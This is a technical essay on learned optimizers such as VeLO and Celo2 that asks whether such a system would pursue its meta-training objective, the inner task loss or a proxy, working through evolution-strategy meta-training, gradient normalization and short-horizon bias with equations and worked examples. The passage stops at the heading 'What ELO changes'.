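# Which objective a learned optimizer would be pursuing, if it pursues any

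## How a learned optimizer is trained and then used

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes those weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on example data, and the rule that determines each change is the optimizer. For most of the history of deep learning, people have written that rule by hand. Adam, the most familiar example, fits in a few lines of algebra. A learned optimizer replaces the handwritten rule with a small neural network, which gets its own weights from many practice runs in which it trains other networks.

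A learned optimizer therefore involves two measures. The first is the one its designers use to score the practice runs, and that score shapes the optimizer. The second is the loss of the model it is currently training. If a learned optimizer pursues anything, it is not obvious that it would pursue either one, and the answer depends a good deal on the details of training.

### From a fixed rule to a network

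Write $\phi^t$ for the weights of the model in training after $t$ steps, and $\ell_t(\phi^t)$ for its loss on the batch of examples at step $t$: a single number, lower when the model does better. The gradient $g_t = \nabla \ell_t(\phi^t)$ gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer in common use, moves each weight against its gradient:

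$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t - \alpha\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and the user has to find a good value by trial. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and uses them to set a separate step for each weight. Its formula is still fixed, and the user still has to search for good settings.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, replaced the term $\alpha g_t$ with a neural network $U$ that has weights $\theta$ of its own:

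$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t - U(g_t, \ldots;\, \theta)$$

The dots stand for further inputs. If $U$ simply multiplied the gradient by $\alpha$, this would be SGD again. VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer", is the largest attempt so far to build a general-purpose system of this kind, and is the main example from here on. Its smallest component performs the same kind of computation for every weight of the model, so VeLO can train models of any size, including models much larger than those it was trained on.

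### The two loops

An inner run is one complete training of a model by the learned optimizer. It begins with random weights $\phi^0$. At each step, the model processes a batch, which gives a loss and a gradient, and $U$ turns these into an update to the model's weights. After $N$ steps, the run ends with weights $\phi^N$. The optimizer's own weights $\theta$ stay fixed during the run, but $\phi^N$ depends on them because a different $\theta$ would have made $U$ produce different updates.

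Meta-training, the outer loop, changes $\theta$. It requires a score for each inner run, and the average of these scores over many tasks is the meta-objective $L(\theta)$. Designers have scored runs by the average loss over all steps, the loss at the last step, and the loss on data held out from training. VeLO's score was the training loss at the last step.

How does one improve $\theta$ given only such a score? In principle one could differentiate through all $N$ steps of the run, but over long runs gradients of that sort tend to explode or vanish. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies instead. They drew random noise $\epsilon$, added it to $\theta$ in one copy of the optimizer and subtracted it in another, let each copy train a model, and compared the results:

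$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i \left[ L(\theta + \epsilon_i) - L(\theta - \epsilon_i) \right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the copy with added noise finishes at a lower loss, $\theta$ moves in the direction of that noise. Both copies start from the same model weights and process the same batches, so most of the difference in score comes from the difference in $\theta$. VeLO's inner runs were scored only after they reached their assigned length, whereas many other systems estimate the gradient from short segments of a run.

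An inner run may contain thousands of updates, but the outer loop receives one number for all of them, with no indication of which updates helped. The outer loop passes back only a new $\theta$. The meta-objective affects the learned optimizer by changing its weights between runs, and is never an input to $U$.

Metz and colleagues repeated this cycle across a wide range of tasks, including training image classifiers, autoencoders, language models and other learned optimizers. They randomly varied the width, depth, dataset and activation function, and favoured small, quick models to limit the compute needed. Runs lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps at first, and up to 200,000 later. The whole process took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

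### What VeLO computes, and from what

VeLO consists of an upper and a lower network. The upper network is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. It has 512 hidden units, and one copy runs for each tensor of the model (a tensor is a block of weights, such as the matrix of one layer). The lower network is a feedforward network with two hidden layers of four units each, and it runs once for every weight. A model may have millions of weights but only dozens or hundreds of tensors, so the designers could make the upper network large but had to keep the lower one tiny.

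The LSTM's output sets the weights of the tiny network by mixing sets of weights from a bank that meta-training produced. It also sets a multiplier for the step size. The tiny network then produces the update for its one weight, and VeLO scales that update by the multiplier and by the overall size of the tensor. The LSTM copies also share a common signal, so what happens in one layer can affect the updates in another. The effective update rule can therefore differ between layers and between the start and the end of training, even though $\theta$ is constant during a run.

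VeLO's inputs fall into four groups.

- **Gradient statistics.** These include running averages of the gradient over three timescales and running averages of its square, much as in Adam.
- **Parameter values.** The tiny network receives information about the individual weight, and the LSTM receives summary statistics for the whole tensor.
- **The training loss.** VeLO keeps running averages of the loss over ten timescales and compares them, which gives values near −1 when the loss is falling, near 0 when it is flat and near +1 when it is diverging. The LSTM thus gets the trend of the loss and not its height.
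- **The fraction of training completed.** With $T$ for the planned number of steps, the LSTM receives $\tanh(10(t/T - s))$ for nine values of $s$ from 0.03 to 1.1. Each of these works as a soft switch that flips as the run passes the fraction $s$.

The last two groups matter most for the question of targets. Unlike SGD, VeLO can respond to how close training is to ending. It can also respond to whether its recent updates have been working.

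### What changes at deployment

After meta-training, $\theta$ is frozen. A user supplies a new model, new data and a loss, and the inner loop runs as before. The outer loop, which computed the meta-loss and compared perturbed copies, no longer runs, so even a run that ends badly leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The LSTM's memory and the running averages change during a run, but they ordinarily reset before the next one.

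The user also has to supply the planned number of steps. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) argued in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* that this undermines the description of VeLO as free of hyperparameters, because the results can depend heavily on the number. They set the step count to match either all or 75% of a benchmark task's time budget. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the shorter setting on a click-prediction task, and only with the longer one on a task with graph-structured data.

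The user's task may differ from the practice tasks. Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on reinforcement learning, which was absent from meta-training, by using it to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. The ant learned a gait under one training method, but did worse than with Adam, and learned only to stand still under another.

### Learned optimizers in 2026

Hand-designed optimizers remain the usual choice in practice. In its original evaluation, VeLO beat every optimizer for which only the learning rate had been tuned, on a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks, but it fell behind on models above roughly 500 million parameters. Rezk and colleagues compared it with five standard optimizers at default settings on four larger workloads and found that it reached the lowest training loss on only one.

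The compute needed for meta-training has since fallen sharply. *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 24 GPU-hours. Its successor, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), needed 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO. Celo2 was meta-trained only on tiny image classifiers, using 8-by-8-pixel images, but could still train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its meta-training. It also beat a well-tuned version of Adam on that task.

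Learned optimizers do not yet consistently beat hand-designed ones. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved Celo2 further with a new meta-training method. Their version beat Muon, a strong recent hand-designed optimizer, on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. On twelve mostly small tasks that Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) used in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, VeLO averaged 4.5% better than Adam at its default settings, while Celo2 averaged 6% worse. Nine of the twelve tasks used graph networks, which were absent from VeLO's meta-training, so the older, more compute-intensive system can still perform well on small models of an unfamiliar kind.

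Celo2 is also less useful for studying which objective a learned optimizer would pursue. Its network receives neither the training loss nor the fraction of training completed, and the user sets the step size and its schedule. VeLO has the inputs a system would need to steer training towards a good final result, so if any current learned optimizer plausibly pursues an objective, VeLO does.

### Three candidate targets

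The meta-objective is a candidate because VeLO's weights were selected for scoring well on $L$, averaged over a wide distribution of tasks. A system with this target would, while training a user's model, produce updates to improve a score that nobody computes any more, much as a pianist can keep playing to a teacher's standards long after lessons end. The target is hard to detect in VeLO's case because the score for each practice run was itself a training loss. It is easier to detect when designers score practice runs on one loss and supply gradients from another.

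Another candidate is the inner task loss, which is the loss of the model being trained. This objective would change with every run, for example from click prediction to image recognition. VeLO receives information about this loss directly, through the gradients and the loss trend. The objective is also ambiguous, because it could be the loss after the next step or the loss at the end of the run, at step $N$, and these can conflict. Suppose that at step 2,000 of a 10,000-step run, one possible update lowers the loss immediately, while another raises it slightly but leaves the model better placed for the remaining 8,000 steps. An optimizer aimed at the next-step loss would produce the first update, and one aimed at the end-of-run loss would produce the second.

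A learned optimizer might also pursue a proxy for training progress, meaning a quantity that correlated with success in meta-training but wasn't scored. One example is an immediate fall in loss, since runs that end with a low loss have usually had a falling loss along the way. A proxy could also be more peculiar, such as keeping VeLO's own loss-trend inputs close to −1, or keeping step sizes on a certain curve as the run proceeds. On familiar tasks, a system that pursued a good proxy might get almost the same results as one that pursued success itself. The difference would show on unfamiliar tasks, where the proxy no longer tracks success.

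### What the "if" leaves open

We can ask which objective would be the right one to attribute to a learned optimizer without assuming that it pursues any, just as we can ask which party a neighbour would vote for without assuming that she votes.

The name "optimizer" describes what a system's outputs do to another network's loss, which doesn't establish that the system pursues an objective. SGD is also an optimizer, using one multiplication and one subtraction per weight, and few people would say that it has goals. VeLO is far more complicated, but at each step it still performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic from inputs to update. Nothing in its design lists alternative updates and ranks them by their likely results. Meta-training might have produced an equivalent process inside the LSTM, but that is an empirical question, and Metz and colleagues left reverse-engineering VeLO's techniques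 as an open problem.

Whether VeLO pursues an objective also depends heavily on what "pursuing" requires. One could reasonably doubt that VeLO qualifies if pursuing requires an internal criterion for comparing options, but the idea is much easier to accept if it only requires behaviour that reliably steers towards an outcome and adjusts when conditions change.

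## The objective VeLO was selected for

The main text of the VeLO paper defines the meta-objective as $L(\theta) = \ell_N(\phi^N)$, the training loss of the model at the end of its inner run. The appendices describe several steps between that loss and an update to VeLO's weights. The designers averaged over a sample of tasks that favoured quick ones, smoothed the scores with random noise, and rescaled each task's contribution in a way that, by their own account, left them without a well-defined objective. The claim that VeLO pursues its meta-objective therefore depends on how much of that objective these steps preserved.

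### How one run got its score

The loss on a single batch depends partly on which examples happen to be in it. Metz and colleagues therefore tested each finished model on additional batches.

The score depended only on the final loss, so an inner run that stalled for thousands of steps and then recovered scored the same as one whose loss fell smoothly to the same value. Most earlier learned optimizers had been selected for low average loss over the run, but the team found that selecting for low final loss produced optimizers that trained models to lower final losses.

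Metz and colleagues write that VeLO's meta-training involved no notion of validation loss (the loss on held-out data). Moudgil and colleagues at one point describe VeLO as optimized for the lowest final validation loss, but this looks like a slip.

Runs that failed completely may have had no effect. Google's *Source code for learned_optimization.outer_trainers.full_es* (2021), from the library that the VeLO team built, takes the difference between the final losses of the two perturbed copies and replaces it with zero if it is infinite or undefined. A perturbation that made the loss infinite would then not be penalized, while one that led to a merely bad loss would be, even though $L(\theta)$, taken literally, would treat the infinite loss as worse.

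### Complete runs of varying length

VeLO's inner runs all went to their assigned end, so it doesn't fit the common description of learned optimizers as products of truncated training. That description is accurate for many others. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used truncation for VeLO's predecessor, and Celo2's designers updated its weights after every 50 steps of an inner run, using the average loss.

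The assigned end varied from run to run. The designers drew it from a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of length the same probability. With the initial range of 200 to 20,000 steps, half of all runs would have fewer than 2,000. In the last phase of meta-training, after noticing that VeLO did poorly on long runs, they fine-tuned it with the maximum raised to 200,000. Under that range, half the runs would still have fewer than about 6,300 steps, but a third would have more than 20,000. (The appendix that defines the meta-objective gives 20,000 as the limit for both periods. Three other passages in the appendices give 200,000 for the later one, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

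A 300-step run under this scheme was a complete training run. VeLO received its progress through the run as an input and could make smaller updates as the end approached. A truncated method might instead take 300 steps from the middle of a 10,000-step run and score the optimizer on those alone, which can favour updates that reduce the loss early.

Meta-training on complete runs takes a lot of compute because each run yields only one estimate of how $\theta$ should change. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (2023) compared several methods on a task from VeLO's own meta-training distribution, a small image classifier trained for 1,000 steps. Full-length evolution strategies took nine times as long as the fastest method to reach the same meta-loss. Truncated evolution strategies never reached it during the experiment. Metz and colleagues used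 complete runs anyway because they made it straightforward to target the final loss and reduced the traffic between thousands of machines.

### The smoothed loss

Because evolution strategies compare perturbed copies of the optimizer, they estimate the gradient of a related function, and not quite of $L$ itself:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[L(\theta + \epsilon)\right], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

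This is the average score of a cloud of optimizers centred on $\theta$, with $\sigma$ setting the width of the cloud. Moving $\theta$ slides the cloud across a fixed landscape. The heights of the landscape stay the same, and only the probability of landing on each point changes. Differentiating the Gaussian probability, and leaving $L$ alone, gives

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\epsilon\, L(\theta + \epsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\epsilon \left(L(\theta + \epsilon) - L(\theta - \epsilon)\right)\right]$$

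The second form follows because $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ are equally likely. Replacing the expectation with an average over $n$ pairs gives the estimator used for VeLO. It doesn't use the slope of $L$, so it works even where $L$ is jagged. This appealed to VeLO's designers because the course of an inner run can be extremely sensitive to the exact value of $\theta$, and without smoothing, meta-training is often very unstable.

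The best weights under $L$ can differ from the best weights under $L_\sigma$. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tests evolution strategies on a two-dimensional landscape with high reward on a ring and none in the hole inside it. With wide noise, evolution strategies put the centre of the cloud in the hole, because most of the cloud then landed on the ring. With very narrow noise, the centre stopped at the edge of the hole.

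Every run that contributed to a meta-gradient (an estimate of how the meta-objective changes with VeLO's weights, $\theta$) used a noisy copy of $\theta$ rather than $\theta$ itself. VeLO's final weights are the centre of a cloud of such copies. The centre is unlikely to perform badly while the copies around it perform well, because the team kept testing saved versions on hundreds of tasks. It is more plausible that training favoured weights that are robust to small changes. In a simulated walking task, Lehman and colleagues found that controllers trained by evolution strategies withstood changes to their weights better than controllers trained by a standard reinforcement learning method.

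$L_\sigma$ could still be the meta-objective that VeLO was selected for, because it is a single function that gives every $\theta$ one score.

### A task mix tilted towards speed

The meta-objective averages over tasks, the models' starting weights, the order of the data, and run lengths. It also averages over some deliberate handicaps. For example, in about 5% of tasks, the optimizer received gradients between one and eight steps late.

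The choice of tasks matters most, and the compute required heavily influenced it. The time needed for one training step varied by up to four orders of magnitude across possible tasks, so sampling evenly would have used most of the compute on a few slow ones. Timing each candidate directly was impractical because compiling it could take minutes. Metz and colleagues instead timed about 10,000 tasks, trained a small network to predict the time from a task's description, and rejected tasks whose predicted time exceeded a limit.

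VeLO's designers drew the time limit at random for each task. The strictest limit, 20 microseconds per step, had a stated probability of 0.65, and the loosest, one millisecond, had 0.05. (The four stated probabilities add up to 1.1, so at least one is wrong.) When the limit was below 100 microseconds, the task came from one of five families of image models. Language models, larger residual networks and the training of other learned optimizers could be chosen only at the looser limits. If the designers then chose evenly among the nine families, language models made up less than a tenth of the mix.

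The hardware could have pushed the average further in the same direction, because a machine working on a quick task returned more meta-gradients per hour than one working on a slow task. To compensate, the team gave each machine several tasks, usually eight, to cycle through, which made the rates more even but not fully equal. They also discarded meta-gradients based on weights that were too out of date, and slow tasks were more likely to produce those.

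Meta-training used only the smallest problems for about the first 17 days of a roughly month-long run. The designers moved to larger problems when they saw signs that VeLO was overfitting to its meta-training tasks, and to still larger ones in the last phase. The "average over tasks" was therefore a different average at different times. If the designers had simply followed the gradient of $L_\sigma$ within each phase, one could still write down the function that each phase was minimizing, but the next step in the procedure rules that out.

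### Meta-gradients of equal length

Losses on different tasks have no common scale. An image model's loss might be in the thousands because it sums the errors of all pixels, while a classifier's loss might be around 2. If their meta-gradients are added, the image model's meta-gradient makes up almost all of the sum.

The team tried rescaling the losses by hand, with a formula for each family that kept values between −10 and 10. This gave worse results. They also tried measuring each loss against the performance of ordinary optimizers, using another network to predict that performance. They thought this was closer to the right answer in the long run, but it added a lot of complexity and did no better. In the end they rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging:

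$$G(\theta) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\nabla L_k(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_k(\theta) \rVert}$$

Here $L_k$ is the end-of-run loss on task $k$. Similar methods are common for networks that learn several tasks at once. *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) explains that normalization keeps large gradients from dominating the update, so every task contributes equally to the update's direction.

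Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this comes "at the cost of losing a well-defined meta-objective". For example, suppose that $\theta$ is a single number and there are three tasks. When $\theta$ increases slightly, the loss on task A rises steeply and the losses on B and C fall gently.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | 10 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| Normalized slope | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
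| Change in loss if $\theta$ rises by 0.1 | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

The summed loss has a slope of 8, so gradient descent on the sum would lower $\theta$. The normalized slopes add up to −1, so normalized descent raises $\theta$, which increases the summed loss. With one parameter, normalization keeps only the sign of each slope, so the two tasks with negative slopes outweigh the one with a positive slope. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) gives a related counterexample, in which an optimizer that uses only signs fails to reach the minimum because it discards the gradients' sizes.

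This is not necessarily a mistake, because the 10 in the table depends on the units of task A's loss. Dividing that loss by 100 changes the slopes to 0.1, −1 and −1. Raising $\theta$ then lowers the plain sum too, although the three tasks are the same as before. The normalized step is the same in both cases. If the units are arbitrary, so is the summed loss, and failing to minimize it matters little.

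Noise causes a separate problem, even with one task. *Momentum Improves Normalized SGD* (2020) describes a gradient estimate that is usually slightly positive and occasionally strongly negative. If it equals 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, its average is zero, so $\theta$ should on average stay where it is. But normalization turns these values into +1 and −1, which average 0.8. Averaging thousands of normalized estimates cannot undo this distortion, because each estimate is normalized before the averaging. VeLO's meta-gradients were also noisy estimates. In the later phases, each came from a single task configuration with eight variants, so the team had good reason to warn that normalization could produce steps that don't descend at all.

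### Whether any single function remains

Normalizing a task's meta-gradient weights the task by $1/\lVert \nabla L_k(\theta) \rVert$. *RotoGrad* (Javaloy and Valera, 2021) also expresses its normalization for multi-task networks as weights, which the method recalculates at every step. If the weights were constant, VeLO's meta-objective would be a weighted sum of the $L_k$. But they depend on $\theta$, so when the slope for one task flattens during meta-training, that task's weight grows.

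With a single meta-parameter, these steps still descend a function, but it is one that nobody chose rather than the sum of the task losses. Suppose that each task has one best value of $\theta$ and that its loss rises on both sides of that value. Normalized descent then moves towards whichever side has more of the best values and settles at their median, which minimizes the total distance to the best values.

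With two or more parameters, there may be no such function. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, apply a standard test to an update rule from reinforcement learning. If a smooth field of updates $(F_1, F_2)$ is the gradient of some function of $x$ and $y$, then $\partial F_1/\partial y$ must equal $\partial F_2/\partial x$, because both are the same second derivative. Take a single task with loss $\frac{1}{2}x^2 + 2y^2$. Its gradient is $(x, 4y)$, and the normalized gradient is

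$$F = \frac{(x,\; 4y)}{\sqrt{x^2 + 16y^2}}$$

At $x = y = 1$, the two derivatives are about −0.23 and −0.06. Because they differ, $F$ isn't the gradient of any function. This is harmless for one task without noise, since $F$ still points directly uphill on the task's loss and only the step length changes. But when the sum includes several tasks with different and shifting weights, there is no longer one loss that every step lowers, as the three-task example showed.

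In the claim "VeLO pursues the meta-loss", "the meta-loss" may therefore not refer to any function. Metz and colleagues had no single meta-loss to plot when they wanted to show VeLO's progress, so they plotted the hand-scaled losses they had rejected for training.

Besides the gradient steps, the researchers' own decisions during training helped select the released VeLO, and no formula for $L(\theta)$ includes those decisions. The researchers adjusted the run as it went along, a process they describe as "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated". After noticing divergence on evaluation tasks, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with larger batches. They often judged progress by the 10th percentile of performance over a set of evaluation tasks, because they cared more about decent results everywhere than about spectacular results on a few tasks.

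### What each task still contributes

One can reply that all this concerns only how the tasks were combined. The end-of-run loss on any one task is still well defined, and selection still favoured lowering it. Apart from noise, each task's unit-length meta-gradient points in the direction that would raise that task's loss fastest, and the outer loop steps against the average of these directions.

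This reply is largely right. For a small step of size $\eta$ against $G$, the loss on task $k$ changes by approximately

$$-\frac{\eta}{K}\, \lVert \nabla L_k \rVert \sum_{j=1}^{K} \cos(k, j)$$

where $\cos(k, j)$ is the cosine of the angle between the meta-gradients of tasks $k$ and $j$. If no two of them point in opposing directions, every cosine is at least zero and the loss on every task falls. Javaloy and Valera prove a version of this result for their method. With only two tasks, the sum is $1 + \cos(1, 2)$, which is never negative, so to a first approximation neither loss can rise even if they conflict. It takes at least three tasks to produce the kind of reversal shown in the table.

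An update rule can also work well without being the gradient of anything. Nota and Thomas point to temporal-difference learning, a standard method for predicting future rewards, which converges to a useful answer under suitable conditions although its updates are generally not a gradient. But the update they study drives behaviour towards the worst possible policy in some environments. Each rule therefore has to be tested, and VeLO's designers report that normalization worked well in practice. VeLO beat learning-rate-tuned rivals on 83 benchmark tasks, so it had clearly been selected for something close to low final training loss.

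The remaining difficulty is that tasks can conflict. Suppose a change to $\theta$ would make VeLO better at training image classifiers but worse at training language models. A well-defined meta-objective would determine how much of one to give up for the other. VeLO's meta-training made such trades at rates that depended on how steep each loss was at the current $\theta$, so the same trade could be acceptable early in meta-training and unacceptable later. If VeLO has a target that extends across tasks, its selection history gives that target a clear direction where the tasks agree, but no stable trade-off where they conflict.

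## How the length of training runs changes the target

Researchers use the word "truncation" for two practices. In the first, they score the learned optimizer only on a short training run, for example 100 steps, although users may later run it for 20,000. In the second, they keep the long run and its score but estimate the meta-gradient from short segments of the run. The first practice changes the meta-objective. The second leaves the stated meta-objective unchanged, but some of these estimates are biased, and meta-training then selects for something other than that objective.

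Designers also choose, separately from run length, whether to score a run by its average loss or its final loss. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, meta-trained their optimizers on the average loss over 1,000-step runs. This average counts every step, but it still favours reducing the loss early. A lasting reduction at step 10 lowers about 990 of the losses being averaged, while the same reduction at step 990 lowers about ten.

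### Why quick progress can cost final progress

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, explained the effect of scoring optimizers on short training runs with a model simple enough to work through by hand. The loss is a sum of parabolas, one for each direction in which the weights can move. A direction's curvature $h$ is high if its parabola is steep and low if it is shallow. At each step, the optimizer receives the gradient of a parabola with the right curvature but a minimum displaced at random with variance $\sigma^2$, which represents the noise from training on small batches.

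Let $A$ be the expected squared distance from the true minimum in one direction. The expected loss is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(A_i + \sigma_i^2)$$

No optimizer can remove the $\sigma_i^2$ part, so the reducible loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i A_i$. One step of SGD with learning rate $\alpha$ shrinks the distance by a factor of $1-\alpha h$ and adds some fresh noise. Since the noise is independent of everything before it, the squares add up:

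$$A' = (1-\alpha h)^2 A + \alpha^2 h^2 \sigma^2$$

The greedy learning rate is the one that makes the loss after the next step as low as possible. With a single direction, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{A}{h\,(A+\sigma^2)}$$

Far from the minimum, where $A$ is much larger than $\sigma^2$, the greedy rate is close to $1/h$, which would reach the apparent minimum in one step. Closer to the minimum, the noise matters more and the rate falls. Wu and colleagues prove that along a single direction the greedy rates are also the best rates for any horizon. This is because, in the recursion, a smaller $A$ now never leads to a larger $A$ later, whatever rates follow.

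This stops being true when several directions share one learning rate. The greedy rate becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3 (A_i + \sigma_i^2)}$$

and the powers of $h$ give the steep directions most of the influence. Take a steep direction with $h=1$, $A=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, and a shallow one with $h=0.01$, $A=100$ and $\sigma^2=0$. Each contributes 0.5 to a reducible loss of 1.

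The greedy schedule starts with a rate of about 0.5 and halves the steep direction's share in one step. To keep improving in that direction, it has to keep lowering the rate, which reaches about 0.02 by step 100. The shallow direction hardly moves, because its progress depends on the sum of all the rates so far, and the greedy rates add up to only about 5.

Now suppose the rate is 1 for 90 steps and then falls through 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/11. At a rate of 1, the steep direction makes no progress, because each step removes the old error and adds new noise of the same size. But the rates add up to about 92, and the shallow direction's share of the loss drops from 0.5 to 0.08. The ten decaying steps then bring the steep direction's $A$ down from 1 to 1/11.

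| Reducible loss | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 90 | Step 100 | Average, steps 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rates | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Constant rate of 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Rate of 1, then decay | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

Which schedule does best depends on how they are scored. Greedy rates do best at steps 1 and 10, the constant rate does best on the average loss, and the late-decay schedule does best on the final loss by a wide margin. The late-decay schedule is still in last place at step 90, but its first decaying step lowers its loss from 0.58 to 0.33, below both of the others.

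The conflict arises only with both noise and unequal curvature. Wu and colleagues tested the model with 1,000 directions and tuned a schedule to minimize the loss at step 250. The tuned schedule reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. When they removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the tuned one.

Later work on language-model training uses a similar picture, although real networks are not sums of parabolas. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) treats the loss surface as a river valley. With a high learning rate, the model bounces between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high, but it also moves faster along the river. Lowering the rate at the end lets the model settle near the river, and the loss falls, revealing the progress made earlier.

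### Neural networks scored on short runs

Wu and colleagues then looked for the same bias in neural networks. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its learning rate followed a formula with two parameters, the starting rate and an exponent that set how sharply the rate decayed. They tuned both for runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps.

The best decay exponent for 100 steps was more than a hundred times larger than the best one for 20,000. When run for 20,000 steps, the 100-step schedule ended with a training loss over a thousand times higher than the schedule tuned for the full length. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

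The experiment is evidence about targets because Wu and colleagues took care to rule out a faulty meta-gradient. They computed the meta-gradient exactly over the chosen horizon and gave the tuning enough time to optimize the score well. (They had some trouble with the 20,000-step horizon, and picked the schedules from a map of 2,500 random settings.) The poor results at 20,000 steps therefore came from the score.

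They also adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training, each time looking only five steps ahead. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the learning rate quickly fell to very small values, whatever its starting point, and training slowed down. When they removed the noise from the five-step forecast by using a single batch throughout, the rate instead became so large that training was unstable.

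These rules adjusted only a learning rate and momentum, whereas a learned optimizer is a whole network. Wu and colleagues argue that learned optimizers have the same problem, because an update rule can contain a learning-rate schedule without an explicit learning rate. This is plausible, especially for networks that receive the step number as an input, but it's an argument by analogy.

### Long runs cut into segments

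Estimates from segments of a run can produce the same bias even when the official score covers the whole run. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues demonstrated this with Adam's learning rate in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2019). They trained a small MNIST network for 10,000 steps and started the rate at 0.001, close to its best value. They then adjusted the rate using truncated backpropagation, which differentiates through one segment at a time and treats the weights at the start of each segment as given.

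With short segments, the learning rate fell away from its best value and the loss over the run rose. With segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, the rate rose and the loss fell. Segments near the start of the run pushed the rate strongly upwards, while later ones pushed it slightly downwards. For short segments, the sum of these pushes tended to point away from the true meta-gradient. This bias appeared with all six outer-loop optimizers the team tried.

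This happens because the estimate takes each segment's starting point as given. It includes the noise reduction that a lower learning rate brings in the current segment, but leaves out the fact that every later segment then starts with a model that has made less progress.

Longer segments reduce the problem but create others. When the same team meta-trained a learned optimizer with fixed segments, 10 or 100 steps gave poor results and 1,000 steps gave highly variable ones. They ended up lengthening the segments from 50 to 10,000 steps during meta-training. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) points out that, because training dynamics are so complex, there is no reason to expect every increase in segment length to reduce the bias.

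Evolution strategies have the same defect when researchers apply them to each segment separately. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) are designed to avoid it. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, made two changes to the usual method. Each perturbed copy of the learned optimizer keeps training its own model from one segment to the next, so the consequences of earlier perturbations remain in that model's weights. Each copy also keeps a running total of the perturbations it has had so far. If $\epsilon_\tau$ is the perturbation in segment $\tau$ and $L_t$ is the loss in segment $t$, the estimate is

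$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Big(\sum_{\tau \le t} \epsilon_\tau\Big) L_t\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbations, as in ordinary evolution strategies. PES uses the loss in segment 40 to evaluate all of the first 40 perturbations, while the truncated method would use it to evaluate only the fortieth. PES can therefore detect a change that raises the loss at first but lowers it later.

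Vicol and colleagues prove that the PES estimate is unbiased for a smoothed version of the full run's score. The smoothing differs slightly from VeLO's because the noise changes from segment to segment. In practice, PES updates the learned optimizer after every segment, so by late in a run, several slightly different versions of it have shaped the model. Small updates reduce these differences, but only complete runs between updates remove them.

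One of their tests repeats Wu and colleagues' MNIST experiment with runs of 5,000 steps, cut into segments of 10 or 100. The score was the total training loss over the whole run. Truncated evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule, and PES found the right one. Both methods used the same score, schedule formula and segment lengths, so the difference came from how they estimated the meta-gradient. PES also did better at meta-training a learned optimizer on 1,000-step runs cut into segments of four steps.

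PES's estimates become noisier as the number of segments grows. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023), in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, kept one perturbation for the entire run instead. On a learned optimizer with 5,000-step runs and 10-step segments, truncated evolution strategies failed because of bias and PES performed poorly because of noise, while ES-Single did much better.

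Segment estimates can even serve a score that depends only on the last step. ES-Single's designers rewrite the final loss as a sum of changes:

$$L_T = L_0 + (L_1 - L_0) + (L_2 - L_1) + \cdots + (L_T - L_{T-1})$$

Each segment then contributes the changes that occurred in it. VeLO uses both final loss and complete runs, but designers can choose them separately.

### What ELO changes

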